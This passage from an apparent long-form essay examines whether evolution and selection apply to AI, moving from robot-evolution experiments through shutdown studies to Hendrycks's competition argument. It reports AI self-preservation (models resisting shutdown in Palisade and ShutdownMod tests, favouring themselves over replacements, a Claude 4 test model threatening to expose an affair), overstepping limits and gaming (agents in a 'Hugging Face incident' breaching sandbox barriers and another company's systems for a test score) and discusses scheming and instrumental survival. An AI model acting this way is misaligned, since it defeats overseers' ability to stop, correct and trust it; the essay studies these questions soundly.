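In robotics, the design of the body can be part of what one generation passes to the next. Most experiments of this kind take place in simulation, because building robots is slow. *Toward Growing Robots*, a history of the field, credits Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack with an early attempt to go beyond simulation, in which they evolved robots on a computer and made the parts on a 3D printer. People still had to assemble the parts and add the motors.

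In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) used a "mother robot", an industrial arm, to do most of the construction of small crawling robots by gluing cubes together. Some cubes contained a motor. Each design had a "genome" of one to five genes, and each gene specified which cube to pick up, how to turn it, where to attach it and how any motor in it should move. The arm carried the finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved in a few seconds. A computer then kept the fastest designs and made new ones by altering or combining existing designs, choosing faster ones more often.

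The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. In the experiment with the largest improvement, the average speed of the best three robots rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second. In the experiment with the smallest improvement, which began with successful designs from earlier runs, it rose from 5.0 to 7.2. These gains came from new shapes and gaits as well as small adjustments. The speeds also fluctuated a good deal. A physical robot does not perform identically every time, so an unchanged design could do worse in the next generation.

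After each test, people took the robots apart by hand. The genomes, which were computer files, supplied the next generation, so even here the bodies were disposable.

The arm's limits determined much of what could evolve. It could not hold a robot heavier than 550 grams, which limited designs to three motorized cubes, and in four of the experiments it could build only designs that stayed upright at every stage. In the fifth, the researchers dropped that condition and steadied the half-built robots by hand. That population had the greatest variety of shapes and was still producing successful new ones in the last generation. In *How we built a robot that can evolve* (2015), Fumiya Iida, one of the three researchers, wrote that the children were too simple to become mothers themselves. He saw no reason why later ones could not, but expected evolving robots always to remain under human control.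 The experiment supports his view of the 2015 robots but provides little evidence that human control will always last.

### Bodies that make learning easier

A body can also affect how well a program learns. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, tested this with simulated creatures, each made of a spherical head and jointed cylindrical limbs. A run began with 576 different bodies. A neural network controlled each creature's movements and learned from scratch over five million interactions with the creature's surroundings. The system then repeatedly picked four creatures at random and made a child, with a slightly altered body, from the one that scored best at the end of its training. The child inherited its parent's body plan but not the trained network, so it had to learn everything again.

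One run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors. During the run, the creatures' average learning time fell by half. One creature's 8th-generation descendant matched its ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time and eventually doubled that score. Selection was based only on the final score, but bodies that were stable and used little energy tended both to learn faster and to score higher, so selection favoured fast learners too. Gupta and colleagues present this correlation as a partial explanation for the faster learning.

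The surroundings in which a body evolved also affected how well it learned. Some populations evolved on flat ground, some on hills, steps and rubble, and some had to push a box across the rough ground. The researchers took the ten best bodies from each setting and trained new controllers for them on eight unfamiliar tasks. The bodies from the box-pushing populations beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight, and the differences grew when the creatures had only a fifth as much practice. Surya Ganguli, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021) that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first simulation to show that changing the body alone could speed up learning within a lifetime.

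Bongard (2011), in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, did almost the reverse. He evolved the controllers of simulated robots while their bodies changed on a schedule he set. The task was to reach a light 20 metres away. At first, each robot began life with an eel-like body and grew legs as it moved. Once a controller succeeded, the robots had to finish growing in two-thirds of a lifetime, then in one-third, until they had legs from the start. Bongard ran 5,000 trials, with four-legged and six-legged robots, five patterns of body change and five light positions.

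Six-legged robots evolved a successful controller faster on this schedule than with a fixed, legged body, wherever the light was. For four-legged robots, the schedule was significantly faster only in the hardest task. The resulting controllers also coped better with random pushes. Bongard suggests this is because they had already had to work in many bodies, and that the legless form let them learn to move before they had to balance. Changing the body only between generations, not during a lifetime, made the task harder than never changing it, because controllers faced an abrupt change in how their movements affected what they sensed.

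These robots show a limit to the idea that a program can run on any suitable machine. A language model gives the same kind of answers from any data centre, but a controller that has learned to walk in one body may make another fall over. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023) reports a similar dependence in a control experiment that kept each robot's inherited controller but replaced its inherited body with a random one. The improvement from learning still grew over the generations, but less steeply than when the bodies evolved too.

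| Experiment | What the next generation inherited | What it did not inherit | What the body contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodbeck and colleagues | Building instructions and motor settings | The physical robot | Speed |
| Gupta and colleagues | The body plan | The trained controller | Faster and better learning |
| Bongard | The controller | The body, which followed a fixed schedule | Faster evolution and steadier movement |

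Gupta and colleagues copied the body plan and discarded the trained program, the opposite of what the common reply describes. So whether machines inherit programs or bodies depends on what their makers copy. Developers of chatbots and agents copy the program. But if a company developed robots by adapting their shapes and controllers together, it would be misleading to say that selection acted only on the program.

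### Simple parasites and clever hosts

Evolutionary success does not require intelligence. The rabies virus has only five genes and no nervous system, yet it manipulates intelligent animals. It travels along the nerves to the brain, where it can make a dog aggressive, and it also collects in the saliva, so the dog's bites infect others.

Rabies shows that the more intelligent party doesn't always win, but it supports the idea that a body of one's own is unnecessary. The virus is inert outside a cell. It is a set of genetic instructions in a protective coat, and the host supplies the machinery that copies it, the legs that carry it and the teeth that pass it on. The virus is much like a program running on someone else's computer. The Morris worm of 1988, a short program with no intelligence, spread in a similar way and slowed or disabled thousands of machines, a substantial share of the internet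 at the time.

People have also used their intelligence against rabies. Louis Pasteur and his colleagues developed a vaccine in 1885, and mass vaccination of dogs later stopped the disease from circulating among them in western Europe and the United States. The virus could not anticipate these campaigns or plan around them. But rabies still kills tens of thousands of people a year, mostly in Asia and Africa, where fewer dogs are vaccinated and treatment is harder to get. Collective intelligence helped only where people organized and paid for the work. Similarly, a simple AI program could spread widely if it were good at getting copied, but people could probably stop it more easily than one that could respond to their countermeasures.

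### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence, and that discussions of "superintelligence" conflate a system's capability with its power. A brilliant AI with no access to anything would have little influence, so people could limit an AI's power without making it less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access its task requires.

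Large human brains appeared long before farming, which supports the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between capability and power. The Hugging Face incident makes that distinction less reassuring. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access, but they got it because they were good at finding weaknesses in the barriers. Enough capability can therefore produce power when the barriers are imperfect. OpenAI has nevertheless responded largely with the kinds of measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including stronger isolation, less internet access, tighter control over weights and more monitoring. Whether these measures keep working as models improve will be a better test of their view than any argument about the word "superintelligence".

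The blogger oliviahelens questions another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning in her reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She accuses them of concluding that AI is just another tool because its effects arrive gradually. That conclusion could be false even if the effects are gradual. Companies may take decades to give AI systems access to their accounts, factories and customers, but they would still be transferring power to those systems.

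### Chips, electricity and repair

Although a program can outlive any one machine, it cannot run without machines, and people make and maintain them. A single company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, which miners, power-station crews, electricians and lorry drivers help provide. An AI that harmed these people would soon run short of working computers.

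The Hugging Face incident includes two small examples of this dependence. In early July, the agents' heavy activity brought down the internal OpenAI service they were using to exchange messages. Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs, and it later quarantined the research model's weights. OpenAI could shut the agents down because they were running on its computers.

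But someone has to know there is a reason to shut them down. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know it existed or understand what it meant. Tests resumed after the repairs, the agents set up a new board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. People may also be unwilling to switch off a system they rely on for work. A hospital or a bank that runs on AI could not stop using it for a week without harming its patients or customers.

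Dependence on people also does not prevent evolutionary success. Modern wheat relies on farmers to sow it, yet it covers more land than almost any other crop. An AI model that needs people to supply its chips and electricity could likewise become very common, as long as people want to keep running it. Selection can still act on AI systems that physically depend on people, although that dependence limits what they could do against human wishes.

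Capable robots could eventually reduce this dependence by taking over mining, construction and repair. In *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart*, the roboticist Malcolm MacIver, writing about Bongard's experiment, admitted that research robots break all the time and that industrial robots do better only in very predictable surroundings. He added that better controllers would not solve this, because a robot's materials do not constantly repair themselves as an animal's body does. Robots have since improved, and companies have begun testing humanoid robots in factories and warehouses. As of 2026, however, people still run the supply chains that produce robots and keep them working, and no robot can build a working copy of itself from raw materials. Even an AI system that writes excellent software needs someone to replace a failed power supply. For now, AI systems influence the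 physical world far more through networks and people than through robot bodies.

### Does selection act on hardware and code together?

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, who write about the risks of AI, reject the separation between program and body. They argue that whatever persists and gets reproduced because of its effects on the world becomes more common, without anyone choosing to run evolution as an algorithm. Programmers often dismiss evolution as a slow algorithm that a clever AI would replace with a better one, but Ellen and Landry answer that the results of the better algorithm would be subject to the same selection.

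"Code" here has a much broader meaning than it does in programming. For an AI that no longer needed people, it would include the physical arrangement of its chips and of the factories, mines and power stations that maintained them. Software would be only a small part. Variants of any of these parts would tend to spread if they helped to keep themselves in existence. This would apply even if a single AI controlled everything, because that AI would still consist of many parts.

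Ellen and Landry conclude that such a system would gradually change the world to suit machines. Chips and people need different conditions. Making chips, for example, involves melting silicon at about 1,400 °C, and machines don't need breathable air or farmland. They doubt that the AI could prevent this drift by correcting its own parts, because selection would also act on the correcting code.

Part of this argument is sound. Hardware designs do get copied, and they influence which programs succeed. Neural networks spread in the 2010s partly because graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to run them quickly. Manufacturers then designed chips specially for neural networks, so the chips and the networks adapted to each other. Ellen and Landry's account also helps to explain why programs can move between machines so easily. Chips are solid and standardized, so the same file behaves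 the same way on thousands of them.

But physical parts meet Lewontin's conditions only if their differences pass to later parts. Factories make chips from a design file, so if one chip happens to last longer than others from the same factory, later chips won't share the improvement unless someone notices it and changes the design. At present, engineers and their customers decide what to change, and they want chips that serve human purposes.

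Even if a fully automated economy removed the engineers and customers, selection for self-maintaining machinery would not guarantee an outcome that kills people. In the Price equation, correction during copying can cancel or outweigh selection. An AI that kept checking its factories against a fixed standard might limit the drift for a very long time, or small errors in the checking might accumulate. Ellen and Landry would have to show that correction must eventually fail, and how quickly, and no experiment has come close to the conditions they describe. Their argument matters most for a future in which machines build and repair machines without people. In that future, the design of the body would be part of what AI systems inherit, as well as a source of their power.

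## Whether an AI that was trained, not evolved, would want to survive

A gene or a virus can spread without wanting anything. The popular claim about ruthless machines also depends on the assumption that an AI would try to survive. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, rejected that assumption in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 article in Scientific American.

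### Zador and LeCun's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals, because those with an instinct to survive and reproduce left more offspring.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
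4. An AI's intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people give it.

Zador and LeCun think people connect intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our ancestors. In other intelligent animals, they often don't. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Zador and LeCun did expect AI under human command to cause harm, for example through new weapons and lost jobs.

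Few people who worry about AI dispute the first step. Hendrycks disputes the third for future systems because he expects competition to select among them. The fourth step also assumes that only natural selection produces self-preservation and that training gives an AI the goals its makers intended.

LeCun has kept to this position and proposed a design to go with it. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and scores them against built-in objectives that learning cannot change. He calls such designs objective-driven AI and expects engineers to include guardrails among the objectives. Today's chatbots and agents instead get their behaviour from training, and nobody writes their goals into them directly, so LeCun's reassurance applies less to them than to the systems he wants to replace them with.

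### How training differs from natural selection

Developers usually train a language model in stages, all of which use gradient descent. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Later they train it on example conversations and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score, called the reward, determines how its weights change.

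At each step, the training program applies one rule to every weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Suppose raising one weight by a unit would increase the error by 3, and raising another by a unit would reduce it by 1. With a step size of 0.01, training lowers the first weight by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.01. A real training step does this for billions of weights at once. In natural selection, mutations arise at random, without any such calculation, and whether one spreads depends on how its carriers fare over their whole lives.

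| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which guide how a brain grows | Every weight in the network |
| How often | Once a generation, or 20 years or more in humans | Once per batch of examples, often within seconds |
| On what signal | Number of offspring | A calculated error or reward |
| Who chooses the signal | Nobody | The developers |
| What becomes of an individual's learning | Most of it dies with the individual | It stays in the weights |

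The first row matters more than it may seem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss it in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and everything that natural selection built into the brain had to fit within it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome, and training adjusts all of them directly.

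The rows about the signal matter most to the question of survival. Every animal alive today descends from animals that survived long enough to reproduce. A language model's training score, however, does not depend on whether its developers delete it the next day. This difference supports Zador and LeCun's third step. But a signal that does not reward self-preservation does not necessarily penalize it, and a model can acquire a tendency as a side effect of something that training does reward, as happened with deference in Soubki and colleagues' experiment.

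The two processes also have much in common. Both adjust inner parts to produce outward behaviour, without any understanding of how the parts produce it. In the equation that biologists commonly use for selection on measurable traits, which Russell Lande published in 1979, the average trait moves along a gradient of fitness. Buckman goes further in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He compares gradient descent with human evolution, and human learning with what a finished model picks up within a single conversation. If he is right, a language model has been through something like evolution, though with a different target.

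### The analogy with human evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to warn that a selection process can miss its target. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, yet few people today try to have as many children as they can. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares gave the example of food. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well when both were scarce, but it led people to eat badly once they could make Oreos and Doritos. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the argument with other examples, including artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception, and says that nobody could easily have predicted these from the selection that produced us.

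Applied to AI, the argument is that when developers reward helpful behaviour, the model acquires some inner aim that produces such behaviour during training. That aim may stop producing helpful behaviour when the model gains new abilities or options. The relevant chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. This is an argument against the second assumption behind Zador and LeCun's fourth step, that an AI's goals will be the ones people set. It is not a claim that AI would fear death as an animal does.

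Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human case provides no evidence about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who predict it often point out that human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope explains that evolution worked on two levels. Genes set up a brain that learned during life, and then death erased almost everything it had learned. He supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while the genes update once. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. AI developers put most of their computing power into training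 the model they will use, rather than training a model for billions of steps, discarding it and then making one small change to the design, so AI development has no comparable pool of lost learning that could produce a similar jump.

Pope makes a similar point about goals. He argues that because human brains keep learning throughout life, a hunter-gatherer and a modern office worker are separate training runs of the same learning system, each with different experiences. People who eat junk food are therefore not, in his view, an example of a system trained in one environment and then used in another. He compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution here to learning about car safety from a company that fitted landmines as hubcaps. Its cars exploded for a reason that doesn't apply to other manufacturers.

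*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, since the exact mechanism of a past event rarely recurs. Less learning was also lost at death than Pope's account suggests, because many animals teach their young or leave them an altered environment, such as a beaver's dam. A contributor to the forum discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* thinks evolution is only one example of a more general principle, that rewarding a system for something does not guarantee that the system will adopt it as a goal or even represent it.

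Pope's two-training-runs argument weakens the food example but does not fully refute it. Newborn babies prefer sweet tastes before they can learn anything about food. Genes built that preference, which then rewards learning throughout life. So natural selection did install a signal that matched its "target" only under certain conditions. AI developers face a similar difficulty whenever they use a score as a stand-in for what they want. Pope would reply that developers can watch the result and correct it, which evolution could not do.

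Both sides agree that the processes differ, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the differences make matters worse. In their supplement, they suggest that people became honest and friendly partly because a small genome could not hold a complete guide to lying, and genes that made someone a real friend were a simple way to make that person look like one. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so the simple solution is less necessary. This is speculation about human prehistory, which they partly acknowledge when they say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how these traits evolved. Still, it shows that "AI did not evolve" can support pessimism as easily as reassurance, because evolution gave people kindness as well as aggression.

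### Selection among motives during training

A more exact way to use selection is to apply it inside training, to the tendencies that compete to control a model's behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research published such an account, the behavioural selection model, in December 2025 and restated it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. Its unit is the "cognitive pattern", meaning whatever inside the model drives its choices. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. Mallen asks which patterns act, during training, in the ways that most cause them to have influence after release. He describes three kinds:

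- **Fitness-seekers** aim at having that influence for its own sake, or at something close to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal and seek influence because it gives them the power to pursue that goal.
- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower aims that happened to score well in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes the particular tests it will face.

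A model that pursues any of the three motives as well as possible will behave the same way in training, because it will do whatever earns the most reward. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between motive and fitness is then zero, so selection cannot favour one motive over another. The model's eventual motive depends on other things, such as which one training happens to produce first.

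After release, a schemer might interfere with oversight or with the training of later models, while a kludge is unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind it never encountered in training. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents broke into another company's systems in pursuit of a test score, but we cannot tell from that behaviour alone whether they sought reward in general or followed particular habits of cheating that training had reinforced.

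Mallen lists some large omissions from his model. It leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, which he thinks could turn out to be the main influence on them. It also leaves out culture. Much of human motivation comes from cultural change rather than selection on our ancestors, and he expects the same of AI systems once they can remember more and communicate better with one another. His account identifies motives that could survive training but does not estimate how likely each one is.

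### Survival as a means to an end

The argument that an AI might become a schemer is a special case of an older one. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running, since it could do little for the goal after being switched off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, and explains that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Survival would then be an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals.

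Suppose the robot's only goal is to deliver the coffee, and there is a 5% chance that a passer-by will switch it off on the way. If it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, its chance of success rises from 95% to 100%, so disabling the switch is the better plan even for a robot with no fear or survival instinct. If tampering with the switch carried a 10% risk of spilling the coffee, leaving it alone would be better.

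Russell put a version of this case to LeCun on Facebook soon after the Scientific American article appeared. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He added that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that people could add more safeguards when they noticed bad behaviour. LeCun thus concedes that self-preservation can arise without evolution, at least for the length of a task. The remaining dispute is over whether designers can specify the safeguards well enough and will notice bad behaviour in time.

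The philosopher Elliott Thornley has put the argument in mathematical form. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get the button pressed. For example, suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4. If the chance of a press is 50% when it leaves the button alone, 20% when it tries to prevent a press and 90% when it tries to get the button pressed, the expected values are 7, 8.8 and 4.6, so trying to prevent a press is the best option.

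One of the six assumptions is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad thinks it is natural to question this. When his dog picks up something disgusting, it would rather eat it but drops it when he asks, so a preference can depend on whether somebody has made a request. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress, similarly argues that well-designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, and that the instrumental argument treats them too much like evolved organisms. The objection about evolved organisms fails because the coffee robot has no evolutionary history. The point about conditional goals is stronger, but it describes what designers should build and does not show that training produces such goals.

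Thorstad also finds gaps in the informal argument. Survival can help an agent achieve one goal without being helpful on balance if the agent has many goals, some of which may concern what people want. And arguments about human extinction work only if an agent resists shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe, though a catastrophe would ruin most goals that involve people. So the instrumental argument gives a reason to expect a single-minded agent to resist interruption to some degree. How much resistance to expect from a system with mixed aims, and in which situations, depends on details missing from the argument.

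### Survival learned from human text

Language models could also pick up self-preservation by imitation. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, predicting human text well involves generating realistic conversations and stories with psychologically complex characters. Anthropic's researchers, writing on its Alignment Science Blog, compare a language model to an actor or author who can play a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. They report that the assistant often seems to express emotions such as frustration, although nobody trained it to.

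Most characters in human writing want to live. So do many fictional machines, including HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Zador and LeCun cite as an example of the misunderstanding. AI systems did not go through natural selection, but they could still learn to want to survive from training text written by people, whom natural selection shaped. Zador and LeCun overlook this route in their third step.

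*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not depend on this route, and its supplement gives a reason to doubt it. A model can learn what drunk people say without becoming drunk, and what friendly people say without becoming friendly. By the same reasoning, it could learn what people who fear death say without fearing death itself. Anthropic's comparison of a model to an actor leaves room for a similar doubt, because an actor who plays a frightened character can stop at the end of the scene. But if the model is operating real tools while it plays the part, the consequences may be much the same as if it were afraid.

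Fine-tuning on text can easily make a model at least talk as if it wants to survive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned on short answers that treat the model's continued operation as valuable. In one of these answers, the model is asked whether it is alive and replies that it is not alive biologically, then explains that shutdown would lose unfinished work and what it has learned about the user. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models in 36 scenarios involving threats such as shutdown and replacement. Another model played the human for up to eight turns, and a third scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. In one conversation that scored 8, the model clearly argued against shutdown but did not refuse or deceive.

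### A simulated struggle for food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple creatures competing for food. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and an agent died when it ran out. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but gave the agents no goal.

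In the harshest test, two agents began next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only 33.3% of the time when the path crossed poison that would soon kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, even when the path crossed the poison.

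Masumori and Ikegami regard this as evidence that the models absorbed genuine survival instincts from human text, but several details support a weaker conclusion. The rates in the two-agent test are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each comes from only about six trials, so 83.3% would mean five out of six. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% when a sentence was added describing the agent as a player in a simulation game, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The instructions also mentioned dying and killing, and invited each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". A model that is good at continuing stories might respond to these instructions with a story about survival.

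The models also behaved inconsistently between the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into deadly poison whenever someone told it to. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually refused the poison. A general drive to survive should have pushed each model the same way in both tests. The poison test is also ambiguous, because an agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure could avoid the poison just because the task looked impossible.

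### Refusing to stop in the middle of a task

Thorstad's *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes the best-known shutdown study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. In some versions of the experiment, the rate reached 97% even when models were explicitly told not to interfere.

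Other instructions made a large difference. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then looked for a simpler explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems and also given a conflicting warning, so they may have been unsure which to follow. When the researchers told the models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it, and that its own copy would be wiped.

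The second result is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct, because an agent with one should have resisted more when told it would be permanently deleted. The result fits an agent that was trying to finish its work and had no strong interest in continuing afterwards. But the explanation may matter less for safety than the behaviour. Even if an agent keeps going only because its instructions are ambiguous, it is still running after somebody has tried to stop it, and real instructions are often ambiguous.

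In another test, which Anthropic reported when it released Claude 4 in 2025, the model read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Imitation of fiction is a plausible explanation, because the scene closely resembles a thriller. Instrumental reasoning is also plausible, and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

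### The same decision from two sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preservation without asking models about survival. The researchers wrote a program that generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company must choose between an existing AI system and a replacement with better average test results, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended itself in both roles. A model that considered only the test results would recommend the replacement both times and score zero.

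Of 23 models, 13 scored above 40%. A version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning had the highest rate, at 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%. The inconsistency was greatest when the replacement was less than 2 points better. A model would bring up switching costs and risks that the scenario had not mentioned when it was the old system, but dismiss them when it was the new one. More reasoning usually lowered the rate. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6% when its reasoning mode was turned off.

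Some of this may be advocacy for an assigned side rather than self-preservation, just as a salesperson who changed employers would find new merits in the other product. Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral role, in which the model compared two outside systems. In the models with the highest rates, the answers given as the old system differed most from the neutral answers. But in gpt-oss-20b, one model they examined closely, the neutral answers mostly favored the old system when the difference was small, so in those cases the model was overselling itself when it answered as the new system. Having the model speak for a product other than itself would help to separate loyalty to an assigned side from self-preservation.

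Simple advocacy does not easily explain two further results. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered Qwen3-30B's rate from 76.6% to 67.9%, and its reasoning version's rate from 33.2% to 16.7%. In trials with real model names and test results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. If the models are preserving anything, it seems to include their relatives, which resembles how animals favour their kin. But the models may equally have learned from marketing text that companies recommend their own upgrades. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem and often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse results, so its low rate may come more from deference than from good judgement.

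### Stop requests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary programming work instead of dramatic scenes. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across seven models. The agents could use a digital signature to check whether a request came from the authorized operator.

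Models failed to comply with stop requests in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. In earlier runs, the agents could not check who had sent the request, and most models did much worse. The researchers also placed false stop requests in data that the agents read during their tasks, and the right response to these was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

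| Model | Did not stop, could check the sender | Did not stop, could not check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

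The last two columns suggest that much of what looks like resistance to shutdown is caution about who is asking. When Fable 5 could not check requests, it ignored 23% of the genuine ones but also all but one of the false ones. Once it could check, it always stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anybody, so its behaviour would look excellent in a test that contained only genuine requests.

Caution does not explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of failures came after the agent had checked the request and found it genuine. The most common stated reason was that the task came first (25.8%), and another 8.0% of failures involved work that the agent described as nearly finished. Kimi K3 received a budget warning with an instruction to stop at once, and treated it as a reason to hurry. These reasons match Omohundro's argument and Russell's coffee robot better than they match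 an animal's fear of death, although an agent's stated reason may not be what drove its behaviour.

Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given to the agents as part of a task. A model that had acquired a lasting goal of its own in training might resist more. They also measured only what agents did after a request arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have counted as fully compliant.

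## The argument that competition favours selfish AI

Even if nearly every AI agent stopped when an authorized person told it to, as the agents in Biyani and colleagues' tests usually did, Hendrycks's argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* would still apply, because it concerns which models spread. If some developers build AI systems that put people first and others do not, Hendrycks expects the less scrupulous systems to win more users, money and copies. His reasoning has five steps:

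1. AI systems differ from one another, later ones resemble earlier ones, and people copy some more than others, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures, so selection may come to dominate AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that lead animals to cooperate will not hold between AI systems and people.
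4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.
5. If those systems are also more capable than people, people could lose control of their future.

Few critics dispute that selection can act on AI systems. To show how competition could override caution, Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if the weapons act alone, but will certainly lose the war if they don't allow it. They may well take the risk. He also points out that developers moved on from programs like IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess by rules that people had written and could inspect, to trained networks, which performed better but which nobody fully understands.

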